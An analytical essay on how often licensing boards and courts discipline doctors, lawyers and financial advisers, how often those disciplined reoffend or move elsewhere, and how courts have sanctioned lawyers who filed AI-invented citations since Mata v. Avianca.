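Groundless complaints do not distort the number of sanctions per licensed doctor, but this measure still misses undetected offences. *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, a Public Citizen report by Oshel and Steinbrook, calculates this rate from National Practitioner Data Bank records. It counts 1,196 serious actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. The average for 2021 to 2023 was 0.81 a year per 1,000 licences, 12% lower than for 2019 to 2021. Serious actions include restrictions on a licence as well as sanctions that stop a doctor from practising. They exclude probation, because Oshel and Steinbrook consider most of its conditions unenforceable.

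At that rate, just under 3% of doctors would face a serious action in a 35-year career, assuming every action fell on a different person. Many more would be investigated. Becker's ASC's *25% of physicians have faced a medical board investigation at least once* reports a 2024 survey by the medical website Medscape in which nearly one doctor in four had been investigated. If the prospect of an investigation deters people as arrest seems to, boards may prevent more misconduct than their few sanctions suggest.

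The chance of a serious action varies widely by state. Ohio took 1.82 a year for every 1,000 licences, almost eleven times the rate in neighbouring Indiana (0.17). Pennsylvania's main board took 30 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that doctors in one state behave worse than those in another, so they attribute the differences to the boards.

FSMB, which publishes its own annual summary of board actions, rejects such rankings. HealthLeaders quotes FSMB's chief executive, Humayun Chaudhry, warning that boards differ too much in money, staff, legal powers and autonomy for a fair comparison. Those differences are a good reason not to blame the people who run Indiana's board. They matter less to an Indiana doctor weighing the risk of being disciplined, because that risk is low whatever the cause.

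### Lawyers

About the same share of complaints against lawyers ends without a sanction. In 2003, US disciplinary agencies received 119,863 complaints and publicly sanctioned 3,725 lawyers, according to an American Bar Association survey that LawNext (2005) summarises. They sanctioned another 2,495 privately. That is about one sanction in total for every 19 complaints, close to the 5% that the law professor Leslie Levin estimated in the 1990s.

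Later figures are similar. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* gives the ABA's totals for 2018, and JD Supra gives Virginia's for the years ending in June 2019 and June 2020.

| | Complaints | Lawyers publicly disciplined | Suspensions and disbarments |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 | 119,863 | 3,725 (3.1%) | not given |
| US, 2018 | 83,073 | 2,872 (3.5%) | 2,005 (2.4%) |
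| Virginia, 2018–19 | 3,123 | 67 (2.1%) | 37 (1.2%) |
| Virginia, 2019–20 | 3,091 | 74 (2.4%) | 47 or more (1.5%) |

*The percentages are shares of complaints. A sanction often follows a complaint from an earlier year, so they are approximate.*

The newest figures come from individual states. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) reports that 884 Oklahoma lawyers, fewer than 5% of those licensed, had a grievance filed against them in 2025, and that the state's Supreme Court imposed discipline in 23 cases. The Practice's *After the Complaint* (2026) reports that Massachusetts processed 3,773 complaints in 2025 and sent about 5% of them to formal investigation.

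Lawyers who do receive public discipline seem to be punished more severely than doctors. Up to 70% of those disciplined in 2018 were suspended or disbarred, whereas 39% of medical boards' penalties in the national data bank were severe. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts penalties. In interviews for *Prescribing Justice* (Heumann, Pinaire and Lerman, 2007), New Jersey state lawyers and defence lawyers who handled the cases of doctors with felony charges or convictions also described the medical board as lenient, particularly compared with the way the state treats its lawyers.

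### Why sanctions are rare

Disciplinary bodies mostly wait for someone to complain. Before complaining, a patient has to realise that the treatment was improper, feel harmed by it, know that the board exists and be willing to go through an investigation. Lapaglia's customers had no reason to complain, since they got the prescriptions they had paid for. Colleagues are often better placed to notice misconduct, and many states require doctors to report one another, but loyalty discourages reporting. In the Medscape survey, other doctors prompted 24% of investigations, and patients and their families prompted 34%.

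Hospitals also withhold information from medical boards. Some ask a dangerous doctor to leave quietly, which avoids a report to the national data bank. Three Dallas hospitals did this with Christopher Duntsch, a surgeon who killed or maimed dozens of patients in 14 months. A lawyer who files invented precedents is easier to catch, because the opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to look up the cases.

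Money is another constraint. Most boards depend on licence fees, and their members have an interest in keeping those fees low because they hold licences themselves. In California, renewal fees supply 79% of the medical board's income, and about 77% of its spending already goes on enforcement. The Practice cites a 2023 survey in which spending on lawyer discipline ranged from over $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to under $100 in Ohio and South Dakota.

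Tight budgets encourage settlements. A full hearing is slow and expensive and may lead to an appeal, so the board's lawyer has a strong reason to offer a deal. Board members, who are usually unpaid and have their own practices to run, would also rather approve a settlement than spend days on a hearing. The board's lawyer has little to threaten, because the accused knows this and knows that any hearing would be before members of the same profession. Settlements also tend to describe the misconduct vaguely because the accused negotiates the wording, so other professionals learn less from them.

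Allensworth and Gallagher put most of the blame on professionals judging their own peers. They argue that doctors on a board identify with the accused and lack training in weighing evidence. They also point to a 1980 American Medical Association model that traces misconduct to doctors being "dated", "disabled", "duped" or "dishonest". The first three suggest education or treatment, and only dishonesty suggests removal. Tennessee's board found that 79 doctors had improperly prescribed controlled drugs and let 52 of them keep practicing.

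### Do peers go easy on each other?

*Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2009) found that the share of medical board members who were not doctors had no significant effect on how often a board disciplined doctors. If doctors were lenient with their peers, boards with more outsiders should have punished more. The study used data on 65 boards from four years between 1993 and 2003. It compared each board with itself over time, to rule out lasting differences between states, and allowed for national trends.

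Boards with more staff and more independence disciplined doctors more often. Boards that gained full independence from the state government took 1.66 more disciplinary actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, an increase of 23.5% over the average. Each additional board member for every 1,000 doctors was associated with 1.14 more actions, and each additional full-time employee with 0.28 more. At that rate, a board would have to hire three or four people to get one extra action a year, so making discipline common would take a lot of money.

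Independence here means freedom from other parts of the state government, not from doctors, as the UK tribunal has. It had a significant effect on restrictions and on the total number of sanctions, but not on how many licences boards removed. Staff and board size are therefore a better guide to the sanctions that matter most for incapacitation.

Allensworth and Gallagher reply that Law and Hansen's study could not have detected peer bias properly, because no board in it had a majority of outsiders. Outsiders made up 10% to 30% of most boards and may have deferred to the doctors. Law and Hansen had partly anticipated this objection. As they understood it, boards usually need near unanimity, which would give even a small minority some influence. An older study of data from 1960 to 1977 found that boards with more outsiders disciplined more, but it did not control for lasting differences between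 states.

Adding one or two members of the public to a board appears to achieve little, but the effect of a public majority is unclear. The UK tribunal has a public majority and imposes harsher sanctions, but the UK also introduced pay, training, detailed guidance and public hearings without settlements, any of which could explain the difference. Lawyers also judge one another, but apparently less leniently than doctors do, which is hard to explain by bias towards colleagues alone. Allensworth and Gallagher think this is because lawyers understand procedure and expect some people to lie, which would make expertise at least as important as bias.

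### The case for leniency

Lenient decisions are sometimes reasonable. FSMB argues that education or training can solve some problems, and that probation can protect patients in the meantime. This makes sense for a doctor whose skills are out of date or a lawyer who keeps poor accounts. Massachusetts offers lawyers a course or other help instead of discipline, but only if the violation was low-level, the lawyer has a clean record and no client was harmed. Allensworth and Gallagher also accept second chances when misconduct has a clear cause that treatment or supervision can remove. They oppose second chances for people who have used their licence to exploit others, and would almost never allow anyone a third.

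How well second chances work depends on whether professionals reoffend, and the record gives some reason for concern. Heumann and colleagues found what they call a second-chance tradition in New Jersey. Even revocation is not permanent there, although most doctors who lose their licence never try to get it back.

Removing a doctor also leaves patients without one, and the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* describes persistent shortages and growing demand for care. Nationally, this is a weak argument for leniency. If every board had acted as often as Ohio's, there would have been about 1,600 more serious actions in 2023, or roughly one for every 1,000 licences, and some of those would only have restricted a doctor's practice. The argument is stronger in a town with a single doctor, where suspension could leave people with no care.

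The right to a hearing is harder to dismiss. A professional may have spent ten years and a lot of money earning a licence, and a false or mistaken complaint could destroy that. Requiring notice, evidence and a chance to reply makes such errors less likely, but it also lets a guilty doctor go on treating patients while the case continues. Emergency suspensions in the United States and interim orders in the UK are a compromise. They remove doctors from practice before the case against them is proved, so an innocent doctor may lose months of work.

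## What disciplined professionals do next

Many professionals keep working after a disciplinary body sanctions them, either because they never lost their licence or because they got it back. Allensworth and Gallagher cite an *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* investigation of about 2,400 doctors whom US medical boards had disciplined for sexual misconduct. Half were still in practice. Tennessee's board learned in 2013 that a gynaecologist had apparently traded drugs for sex with eleven patients. It revoked his licence in 2017 and returned it in 2018, on condition that he see patients only with a chaperone.

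### How many are disciplined again

*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) is a review by the Washington Medical Commission, the state's medical board, of its own records from 2008 to 2020. In that time the commission disciplined 975 doctors and physician assistants, 66 of them (6.8%) more than once. The published counts are slightly inconsistent, because if 66 people had at least two disciplinary events each, the total number of events should be at least 1,041, but the review gives 1,011.

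The 6.8% probably understates how many will eventually reoffend, since someone first disciplined in 2019 had only about a year to reappear in the data. But almost half of the repeat discipline (48%) was for failing to comply with an earlier order, rather than for new harm to patients. Other cases arose because a second state's board had also disciplined the same person. Such a sanction can concern the original misconduct, because boards often act on one another's decisions.

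The repeat rate also depends on what counts as a repeat. PBI Education, a company that runs remedial courses for health workers, studied its own graduates in *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* (2022). It tracked 210 Californian clinicians, mostly doctors and pharmacists, for six to eleven years after a course in ethics or professional boundaries. Six of them (2.9%) repeated the misconduct that had sent them on the course. Another 14 (6.7%) did something else wrong, such as breaching their probation, and 28 (13.3%) came back to their regulator for other reasons, such as giving up their licence to avoid a disciplinary case. Adding each group in turn raises the repeat rate from 3% to 10% to 23%. PBI had an interest in a low figure, and it left out people who failed the course and 87 graduates whose original offence it could not establish.

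According to Allensworth and Gallagher, a national study that Grant and Alfred published in 2007 found that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction were over 20 times as likely to be disciplined again as doctors with a clean record were to be disciplined at all. The multiple is so high partly because discipline is rare among other doctors. About a fifth of the severely sanctioned doctors were disciplined again, which implies a rate of roughly 1% for doctors with a clean record.

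Disciplined lawyers seem to reoffend more often. *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market* (Rozema, 2024) matched the jobs of 672,000 American lawyers in 2012 and 2020 to public disciplinary records going back to 1990. About 4.4% of the lawyers had a disciplinary record, according to ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*, which describes an earlier version of the paper. Of those who kept their licence after a first disciplinary action, 48% reoffended and 24% eventually lost it. Lawyers with a previous sanction were 30 times as likely to face discipline as lawyers without one.

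| Group | Period covered | Disciplined again |
|---|---|---|
| Washington doctors and physician assistants | 2008–2020 | 6.8% |
| Californian clinicians after a remedial course | 6 to 11 years | 9.5% |
| US doctors after a mild sanction | not given | 9.7% |
| US doctors after a medium or severe sanction | not given | over 20% |
| US nurses, larger study | up to 5 years | 26.6% |
| US nurses, smaller study | up to 5 years | 39% |
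| US lawyers not disbarred the first time | since 1990 | 48% |

*The Californian figure combines the same and different misconduct. The figures for nurses and for doctors by severity of sanction come from PBI's review of earlier research.*

These rates are a poor guide to which profession behaves worst, because the lawyers' records cover up to three decades, and a missed court deadline or an empty client account is easier to prove than poor treatment. There is very little comparable data from outside the United States. *The Characteristics of Psychiatrists Disciplined by Professional Colleges in Canada* reports that about 6% of the psychiatrists disciplined from 2000 to 2009 were repeat offenders, and that they accounted for 11% of the cases.

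### Why high repeat rates do not show that sanctions fail

Disciplined professionals differed from their colleagues before any sanction. Boards discipline people for doing something wrong, and people who have done so once are more likely to do it again, with or without a sanction. A multiple of 20 or 30 therefore doesn't show that discipline is ineffective.

The multiple doesn't show whether sanctions reduce reoffending. Suppose, as an invented example, that a board sanctions 100 doctors, 40 of whom would otherwise have offended again, and the sanction cuts that number to 20. If 1% of other doctors face discipline over the same period, the sanctioned doctors are 20 times as likely to face it, even though the sanction halved the number who reoffended. The multiple would also be 20 if only 10 of the 100 would otherwise have offended again, and the sanction made them resentful and doubled that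 number.

Disciplined professionals also face closer scrutiny. A doctor on probation may have to give urine samples, submit patient records to a monitor and report to a compliance officer. If the board catches half the offences by doctors on probation and a tenth of those by other doctors, the first group will appear to offend five times as often even if both behave identically. Probation also creates offences that doctors with clean records cannot commit. PBI found that one clinician got into trouble for missing a single sample because the laboratory had closed early that day.

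Other errors make repeat rates too low. Many offences never come to light, and a professional who moves may reoffend in a state that does not know about the first case. Those who lose their licence can no longer break the rules of practice but are still counted. In Washington, none of the repeat offenders whose first offence was sexual misconduct were disciplined for it again. This may be because three of them had their licences suspended and two surrendered theirs.

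To find out whether a sanction changes behaviour, researchers would need to compare equally guilty professionals who did and did not receive it. None of the studies above has a comparable group that did not receive the sanction. PBI argues that creating one deliberately would be unsafe, since it would mean sending people back to work without the usual training or supervision. Researchers could instead compare similar cases that happened to go before strict and lenient panels, but medical boards' records may not be good enough. *Addressing Recidivism* (2022), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, calls the data sparse. It reports that gaps and inconsistencies in the records made it significantly harder for North Carolina's board to draw conclusions from a study of its own opioid-prescribing cases.

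The repeat rates are still useful for prediction. A hospital choosing between two surgeons has good reason to prefer the one with no disciplinary record, whatever effect the sanction had on the other.

### Moving to another employer

Professionals who keep their licence after a sanction can still lose their job. At the 2019 hearing of Michael Lapaglia, the Tennessee doctor who sold prescriptions while on probation, his lawyer told the board that no employer would hire a doctor in that position. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from a book by Allensworth, explains why. Private insurers may drop a doctor with a disciplinary record, and hospitals may refuse to let them treat patients there. A doctor on probation in Tennessee also can't supervise physician assistants or nurse practitioners, who bring in much of a practice's income. Partners then have little reason to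 keep the doctor on.

Employers that still hire disciplined professionals tend to be those that struggle to recruit. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has a serious sanction on record, eight times the rate among all doctors in the state. Maine's courts appointed private lawyers for all defendants who could not pay for one. These lawyers made up 15% of the state's lawyers but over a quarter of those with major discipline in the previous ten years. Public institutions can insure themselves, so they can hire people whom private malpractice insurers would reject. Some may also feel they have no other way to fill their posts.

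Professionals who can't find an employer can work for themselves. Disciplined lawyers at midsize and large firms were a third more likely than their colleagues to leave. Rozema finds that disciplined lawyers were also more likely than similar lawyers to end up with little oversight and unsophisticated clients. Sole practitioners make up 30% of the legal profession and receive 56% of public discipline. In Washington, 53% of the clinicians disciplined more than once worked alone, compared with 7% of all clinicians.

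This could mean that discipline pushes people into solo practice, that working alone leads to misconduct, or that boards are harder on people without a large employer behind them. For lawyers, the first explanation accounts for only a small part of the pattern, since just 12% of solo lawyers with a disciplinary record moved into solo practice after being disciplined. Still, those who do move work where colleagues are least likely to notice a second offence. They may also be under more pressure to cut corners, because a lawyer who gets a flat fee, such as $3,000 to defend a murder case, can lose money by preparing properly.

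### Financial advisers

The best data on what happens after misconduct come from finance. Most American financial advisers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that Congress has authorised to protect investors. FINRA publishes each adviser's jobs, customer disputes and disciplinary history on BrokerCheck, an online register. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

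The study counted six of FINRA's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal convictions, final regulatory sanctions and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About half of the cases were customer disputes, and only about one in six were regulatory actions. The study is therefore mainly about people with a public record of misconduct, few of whom had faced anything like the loss of a licence. Still, the cases were not trivial, as the median settlement was $40,000.

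In a given year, 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct disclosure, and about 7% had at least one on their record. Of currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had at least two disclosures. If misconduct occurred at random, only about 2% would have had a second disclosure in the time available.

Egan and colleagues then compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county in the same year. Those with a record of misconduct were 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a new misconduct disclosure, which makes them about five times as likely as the average adviser. The comparison rules out worse firms and stricter local regulators as explanations, but it can't separate the effect of having been caught from the adviser's character. The risk was 11% one year after a disclosure, about 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine, which is still more than double the ordinary rate.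 One dispute can produce several disclosures in different years, which may inflate the early figures.

Employers do punish misconduct. About half of the advisers with a new misconduct disclosure had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. So of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs and about 22 found new ones, which means roughly 70 were still advising people a year later.

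The new jobs paid less, and the firms were less popular with professionals on a social networking site. These firms also employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

Advisers' records are public, so customers could in principle avoid the risky ones. Egan and colleagues suggest that many customers don't know the records exist or how to read them, and that some firms in effect specialise in serving these customers. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary investors and in counties with older and less educated residents. The researchers call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

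### Moving to another regulator or state

Advisers can also move to work that FINRA doesn't regulate. In the United States, federal rules and FINRA cover the sale of shares and funds, while each state regulates the sale of insurance, including some products that people buy as investments. A person who can no longer work as a broker may still be able to get an insurance licence.

*Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that just over a third of advisers who leave the brokerage industry stay registered in at least one other regime. Advisers were significantly more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those who did went disproportionately into insurance. Switchers with a history of misconduct were significantly more likely to commit it again.

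In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules meant to nudge brokers with bad records out of the industry. According to Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, the proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's regime. Most stayed in financial services, and nearly all of those who stayed had a state registration to sell insurance. Brokers who had committed misconduct under FINRA later had higher levels of misconduct in insurance. This displacement occurred in a licensed profession, where people use their own names and both regulators keep files.

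Doctors and lawyers need a separate licence for each state, so those who lose one may also be able to keep working elsewhere. Wisconsin revoked a neurosurgeon's licence after a patient died from drugs he had prescribed. He still had a licence in Montana, so a federal veterans' hospital in Iowa hired him, despite its policy of rejecting anyone whose licence had been revoked in any state. The Practice reports that he botched more operations before resigning.

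For lawyers, the evidence on moving between states is less direct. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Mobility* (2024) looked at states that let experienced lawyers from elsewhere skip the bar exam. These waivers raised the number of experienced lawyers getting a new licence by 38%, and the additional lawyers had more disciplinary trouble. This suggests that making licences easier to transfer between states attracts some riskier people, though it doesn't establish that the additional lawyers were escaping sanctions.

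### Registers that follow the person

A sanction can affect someone's next job only if the new employer or regulator finds out about it. For American health workers, the main way to find out is the National Practitioner Data Bank, which Congress created in 1986. It records public discipline by state boards, disciplinary action by hospitals, and malpractice payments. Hospitals, insurers and licensing boards can look people up, but patients and journalists cannot. Researchers can download records with the names removed.

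Besides letting dangerous doctors leave quietly, some hospitals ignore the Data Bank's reporting rules or send reports too brief to use, according to complaints from medical boards that Allensworth and Gallagher cite. Boards also rarely check the Data Bank. For $2 per licence holder, a board can receive an alert whenever something new appears there about one of its professionals, but only three boards pay for this.

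When hospitals do report, the state board often does nothing. Wolfe's 2011 Public Citizen report, *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, counted 5,887 doctors in the Data Bank whose hospital privileges had been restricted or removed but who had no action against their licence. They made up more than half of all doctors with such a hospital report. The figures are old, and some of the hospital actions may not have justified a state sanction, although hospitals do not lightly stop their own doctors from working.

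Many state boards also publish their own disciplinary records online. Tennessee has searchable databases for health workers and lawyers, but not for accountants, funeral directors or estate agents. North Carolina's database showed that the state's medical board had once charged Lapaglia over an alleged inappropriate relationship with a hospitalised 16-year-old. Anyone could have found this in a few minutes, but nobody mentioned it in his Tennessee cases.

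BrokerCheck is far more open, since anyone can search it by name, yet the advisers in it still found new jobs. Someone buying insurance may also not know that the seller used to be a broker and has a page there. Publicity makes a sanction harsher because the better employers read the register, but the person can stay in the market as long as some employers and customers don't read it or don't care.

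*Hiding Lawyer Misconduct* (Rozema, 2025) tested what happens when lawyers' disciplinary records are hidden from the public. Since 2007, Florida has shown these records on lawyers' official online profiles and automatically removed them after ten years. About 65% of disciplined lawyers qualified for removal, and the others had lost their licences before then. After removal, lawyers with a hidden record were ten times as likely to offend as lawyers who had never had one, but hiding the record had no effect on whether they offended.

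A ten-year-old record still predicts misconduct, so hiding it deprives clients of useful information. But keeping it online apparently does not deter the lawyer from further misconduct. The study doesn't show whether a record has more effect on behavior in its first few years, when the lawyer is most likely to lose clients and jobs over it.

### Does discipline deter anyone?

The strongest evidence that professionals change their behaviour after an accusation comes from malpractice complaints rather than licensing. *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, by Carroll, Cutler and Jena, uses data on all Florida emergency doctors and the complaints against them. After an allegation, a doctor oversaw 9% fewer patient discharges, and treatment cost 5% more per patient. The extra treatment was not limited to the condition the complaint was about.

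Doctors responded similarly whether the complaint ended in a payment or was dropped, so the accusation itself seems to change what they do, and the eventual penalty seems to add little. That fits Nagin's suggestion that arrest alone can deter. But more expensive care is not necessarily better. The doctors may have been ordering tests to protect themselves, and seeing fewer patients is a drawback. Most malpractice also comes from carelessness or bad luck, so the result is weak evidence of how a doctor who sells prescriptions would respond.

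Training may help with carelessness. The editorial in the *Journal of Medical Regulation* describes a study by CPEP, a provider of remedial education, of over 2,000 reviews of patient charts from doctors being monitored for substandard care. Doctors who had first completed a skills assessment and an education programme were significantly less likely to continue giving substandard care. This is weaker evidence than the Florida studies, because CPEP sells such programmes and doctors who complete one may be more motivated than those who don't. Still, it suggests that some of what boards achieve comes from education rather than fear of punishment.

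All of this concerns people who have already been accused or disciplined. There is almost no evidence on general deterrence, which is the effect on everyone else. No good study seems to isolate how other professionals behave after a board revokes a colleague's licence. Such a study would have to compare professionals who heard about a revocation with similar ones who did not. It would also have to measure misconduct by something other than discipline, because a board that has just revoked one licence may be watching the rest more closely. Law and Hansen's finding that better-staffed boards discipline more doctors does not show whether those doctors' colleagues behaved any better.

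The response to FINRA's proposals is probably the nearest substitute. Thousands of brokers changed what they did because of rules that FINRA had only proposed, which is strong evidence that professionals pay attention to threats against their registration. Most of those brokers moved to a regulator that was not making the threat.

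## Punishing professionals who misuse generative AI

Cases of lawyers citing precedents that a chatbot invented are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the threat of losing a credential prevents AI misuse. Courts have been punishing these lawyers since 2023, usually in public decisions that can now be examined.

### From one case to 2,334

Mata v. Avianca was the first case to become widely known. A passenger sued an airline over an injury, and the airline replied that the claim came too late. The passenger's lawyers drafted their answer with ChatGPT and cited nine cases that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, they produced excerpts from the invented decisions. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The client also lost the chance to make a credible argument from real law. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that the lawyers could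 have made one, because the appeals court had never settled how the deadline worked.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a count of 2,334 as of 23 November 2026. The count excludes false citations that no judge noticed or wrote about.

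Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and those people have no licence to lose. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer. Four dated from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026. The UK has far fewer cases. A separate count by a barrister, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

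Courts rarely establish which model produced the false citations. The database lists the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" for 466 of the 587 lawyer entries. ChatGPT is the most common of the tools named in the decisions, but products made for lawyers appear too. An AI company that wanted to close the accounts of lawyers sanctioned for using its tool's output usually couldn't tell from a decision whether the lawyer had used its tool.

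### What judges can do

A judge controls the case at hand and, within limits, who may appear in that court. The judge can therefore warn or fine a lawyer, order training, strike out the brief, remove the lawyer from the case or bar the lawyer from the court for a time. Disciplinary authorities decide what happens to the lawyer's licence, and in many US states the state's supreme court makes the final decision. Other judges can only refer the lawyer to the disciplinary authorities. In August 2026, for instance, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the Bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

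Fines were the most common punishment in the federal cases Rodriguez collected, ranging from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's legal costs can be much larger. A Florida lawyer who used AI-invented material in four related cases had to pay $85,568. In Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 lawyer entries (27%) include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

Oregon's Court of Appeals uses a schedule to set penalties for false citations and invented quotations. One lawyer's brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations, for which the schedule called for a $16,500 penalty. The court limited the penalty to $10,000 because he had adopted new checks. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, sees the schedule as useful because lawyers can work out in advance what they might have to pay if they skip the check.

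Some judges have gone further. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each of them $2,500. Law360's *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* reports that they had admitted not vetting citations from unlicensed brief writers. Five days later a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute from the case. The law firm Steptoe reports that the judge also barred two of them from every case in the district for two years.

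A lawyer suspended by one court keeps their licence and can practise elsewhere unless other authorities also suspend them. In the Ninth Circuit case, the Justice Department's Board of Immigration Appeals did so within a month, barring one of the two lawyers from practice before the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Its decision, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026), set the suspension at six months to match the Ninth Circuit's. For an immigration lawyer, this second suspension may well be more serious than the first.

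### What happens to the licence

The database marks 116 of the 587 lawyer entries, or 20%, as involving a professional sanction. Only 2% to 4% of ordinary complaints against American lawyers end in public discipline, but the figures are hardly comparable because a case enters the database only after a judge has described the misconduct in writing. The database also doesn't distinguish suspensions from milder sanctions.

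In November 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. He had found the false cases before the hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In July 2026, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended a lawyer for six months for lying about her use of ChatGPT. *'Out of character'* (Mach, 2026) reports that she had no disciplinary history in 30 years of practice. Florida's Supreme Court imposed a two-year suspension in a case that included invented citations. EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026) presents that suspension as the next step after years of warnings and fines.

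Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes the most recent case. In 2025 a Cleveland lawyer, Arleesha Wilson, cited four non-existent cases in a lawsuit against the city. The court told her to produce them or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names, and did not admit using AI until the judge asked. The court fined her $7,500 that October. She agreed to pay $250 a month, but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. On 24 November the Ohio Supreme Court suspended her indefinitely, about a year and a half after the filing.

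Wilson had also neglected clients, one of whom won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it is impossible to tell what penalty she would have received for the invented cases alone. The same is true of the Florida case. None of these four bodies disbarred the lawyer, and disbarment over AI citations appears to be very rare, if it has happened at all.

In Colorado, Ontario and Ohio, the lawyer made things much worse by lying. Federal courts put similar weight on honesty. The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty than its $2,500 fine if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. A lawyer who confesses at once will probably keep their licence. This leniency is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake, but it gives lawyers a much stronger reason to admit an error after someone notices it than to check their citations before filing.

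### Have the sanctions deterred anyone?

Rodriguez thinks penalties have not deterred lawyers from filing fictitious citations. Federal courts saw "an alarming rise" in them after *Mata*, which Rodriguez blames on small and inconsistent penalties. A federal court in Indiana, dealing with a lawyer who had filed invented citations three times, also wrote that earlier penalties had evidently failed to deter. In Law360's *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, a commentator named Joy finds the trend "really shocking" after so much publicity. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified over 1,000 filings with invented citations, and the number was still growing each year.

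More recently, however, the number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. He had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, but that number will rise because more than five weeks of the quarter remained and decisions can take time to reach the database.

Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence about deterrence by itself, because use of AI grew quickly. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work, and Hicks cites another in which the share of law firms' summer associates using it rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If twice as many lawyers use a chatbot and each is a third less likely to make a careless error with it, the number of cases still rises by a third.

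Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) casts doubt on whether this explains much of the growth in known cases, from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. It argues that if people had merely become better at finding cases, they would have found many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a fair point, but it isn't decisive, because the database includes only cases with a court decision. A judge in 2023 who could not find a citation may have taken it for a typing error and moved on.

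The models changed as well. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented or mismatched about 25%. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document. Invented citations can therefore become more common even if lawyers are as careful as before. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline in 2026. That may be right, since Liu and colleagues' test ends just before the decline and can't rule it out.

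The harsh suspensions of June 2026 probably did not cause the decline in cases. Cases were already slightly down in the second quarter, and because the database records decisions, many of the third-quarter cases must concern briefs that lawyers filed before June.

### What the fines are worth

Becker's condition is that people refrain if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. It can be applied here with a mix of real and assumed numbers. Suppose a lawyer files a brief with 15 citations without checking any of them, and each has the same independent chance e of being false. The chance that the brief contains at least one false citation is then 1 − (1 − e)¹⁵. Suppose also that somebody notices half the time. Of the lawyer entries, 27% include a sum of money, and the median sum is $3,000, so the expected payment once somebody notices is roughly $810.

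| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in the brief | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 99% | $400 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 1.23% | 17% | $70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 64% | $260 |

Checking 15 citations might take an hour, which many lawyers could bill at $300 or more. The expected payment is smaller than that for every model except the oldest. The median understates the average because a few awards are very large, and lawyers also risk embarrassment and lost clients. Still, fines alone give a calculating lawyer little reason to check, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat to reputation and licence.

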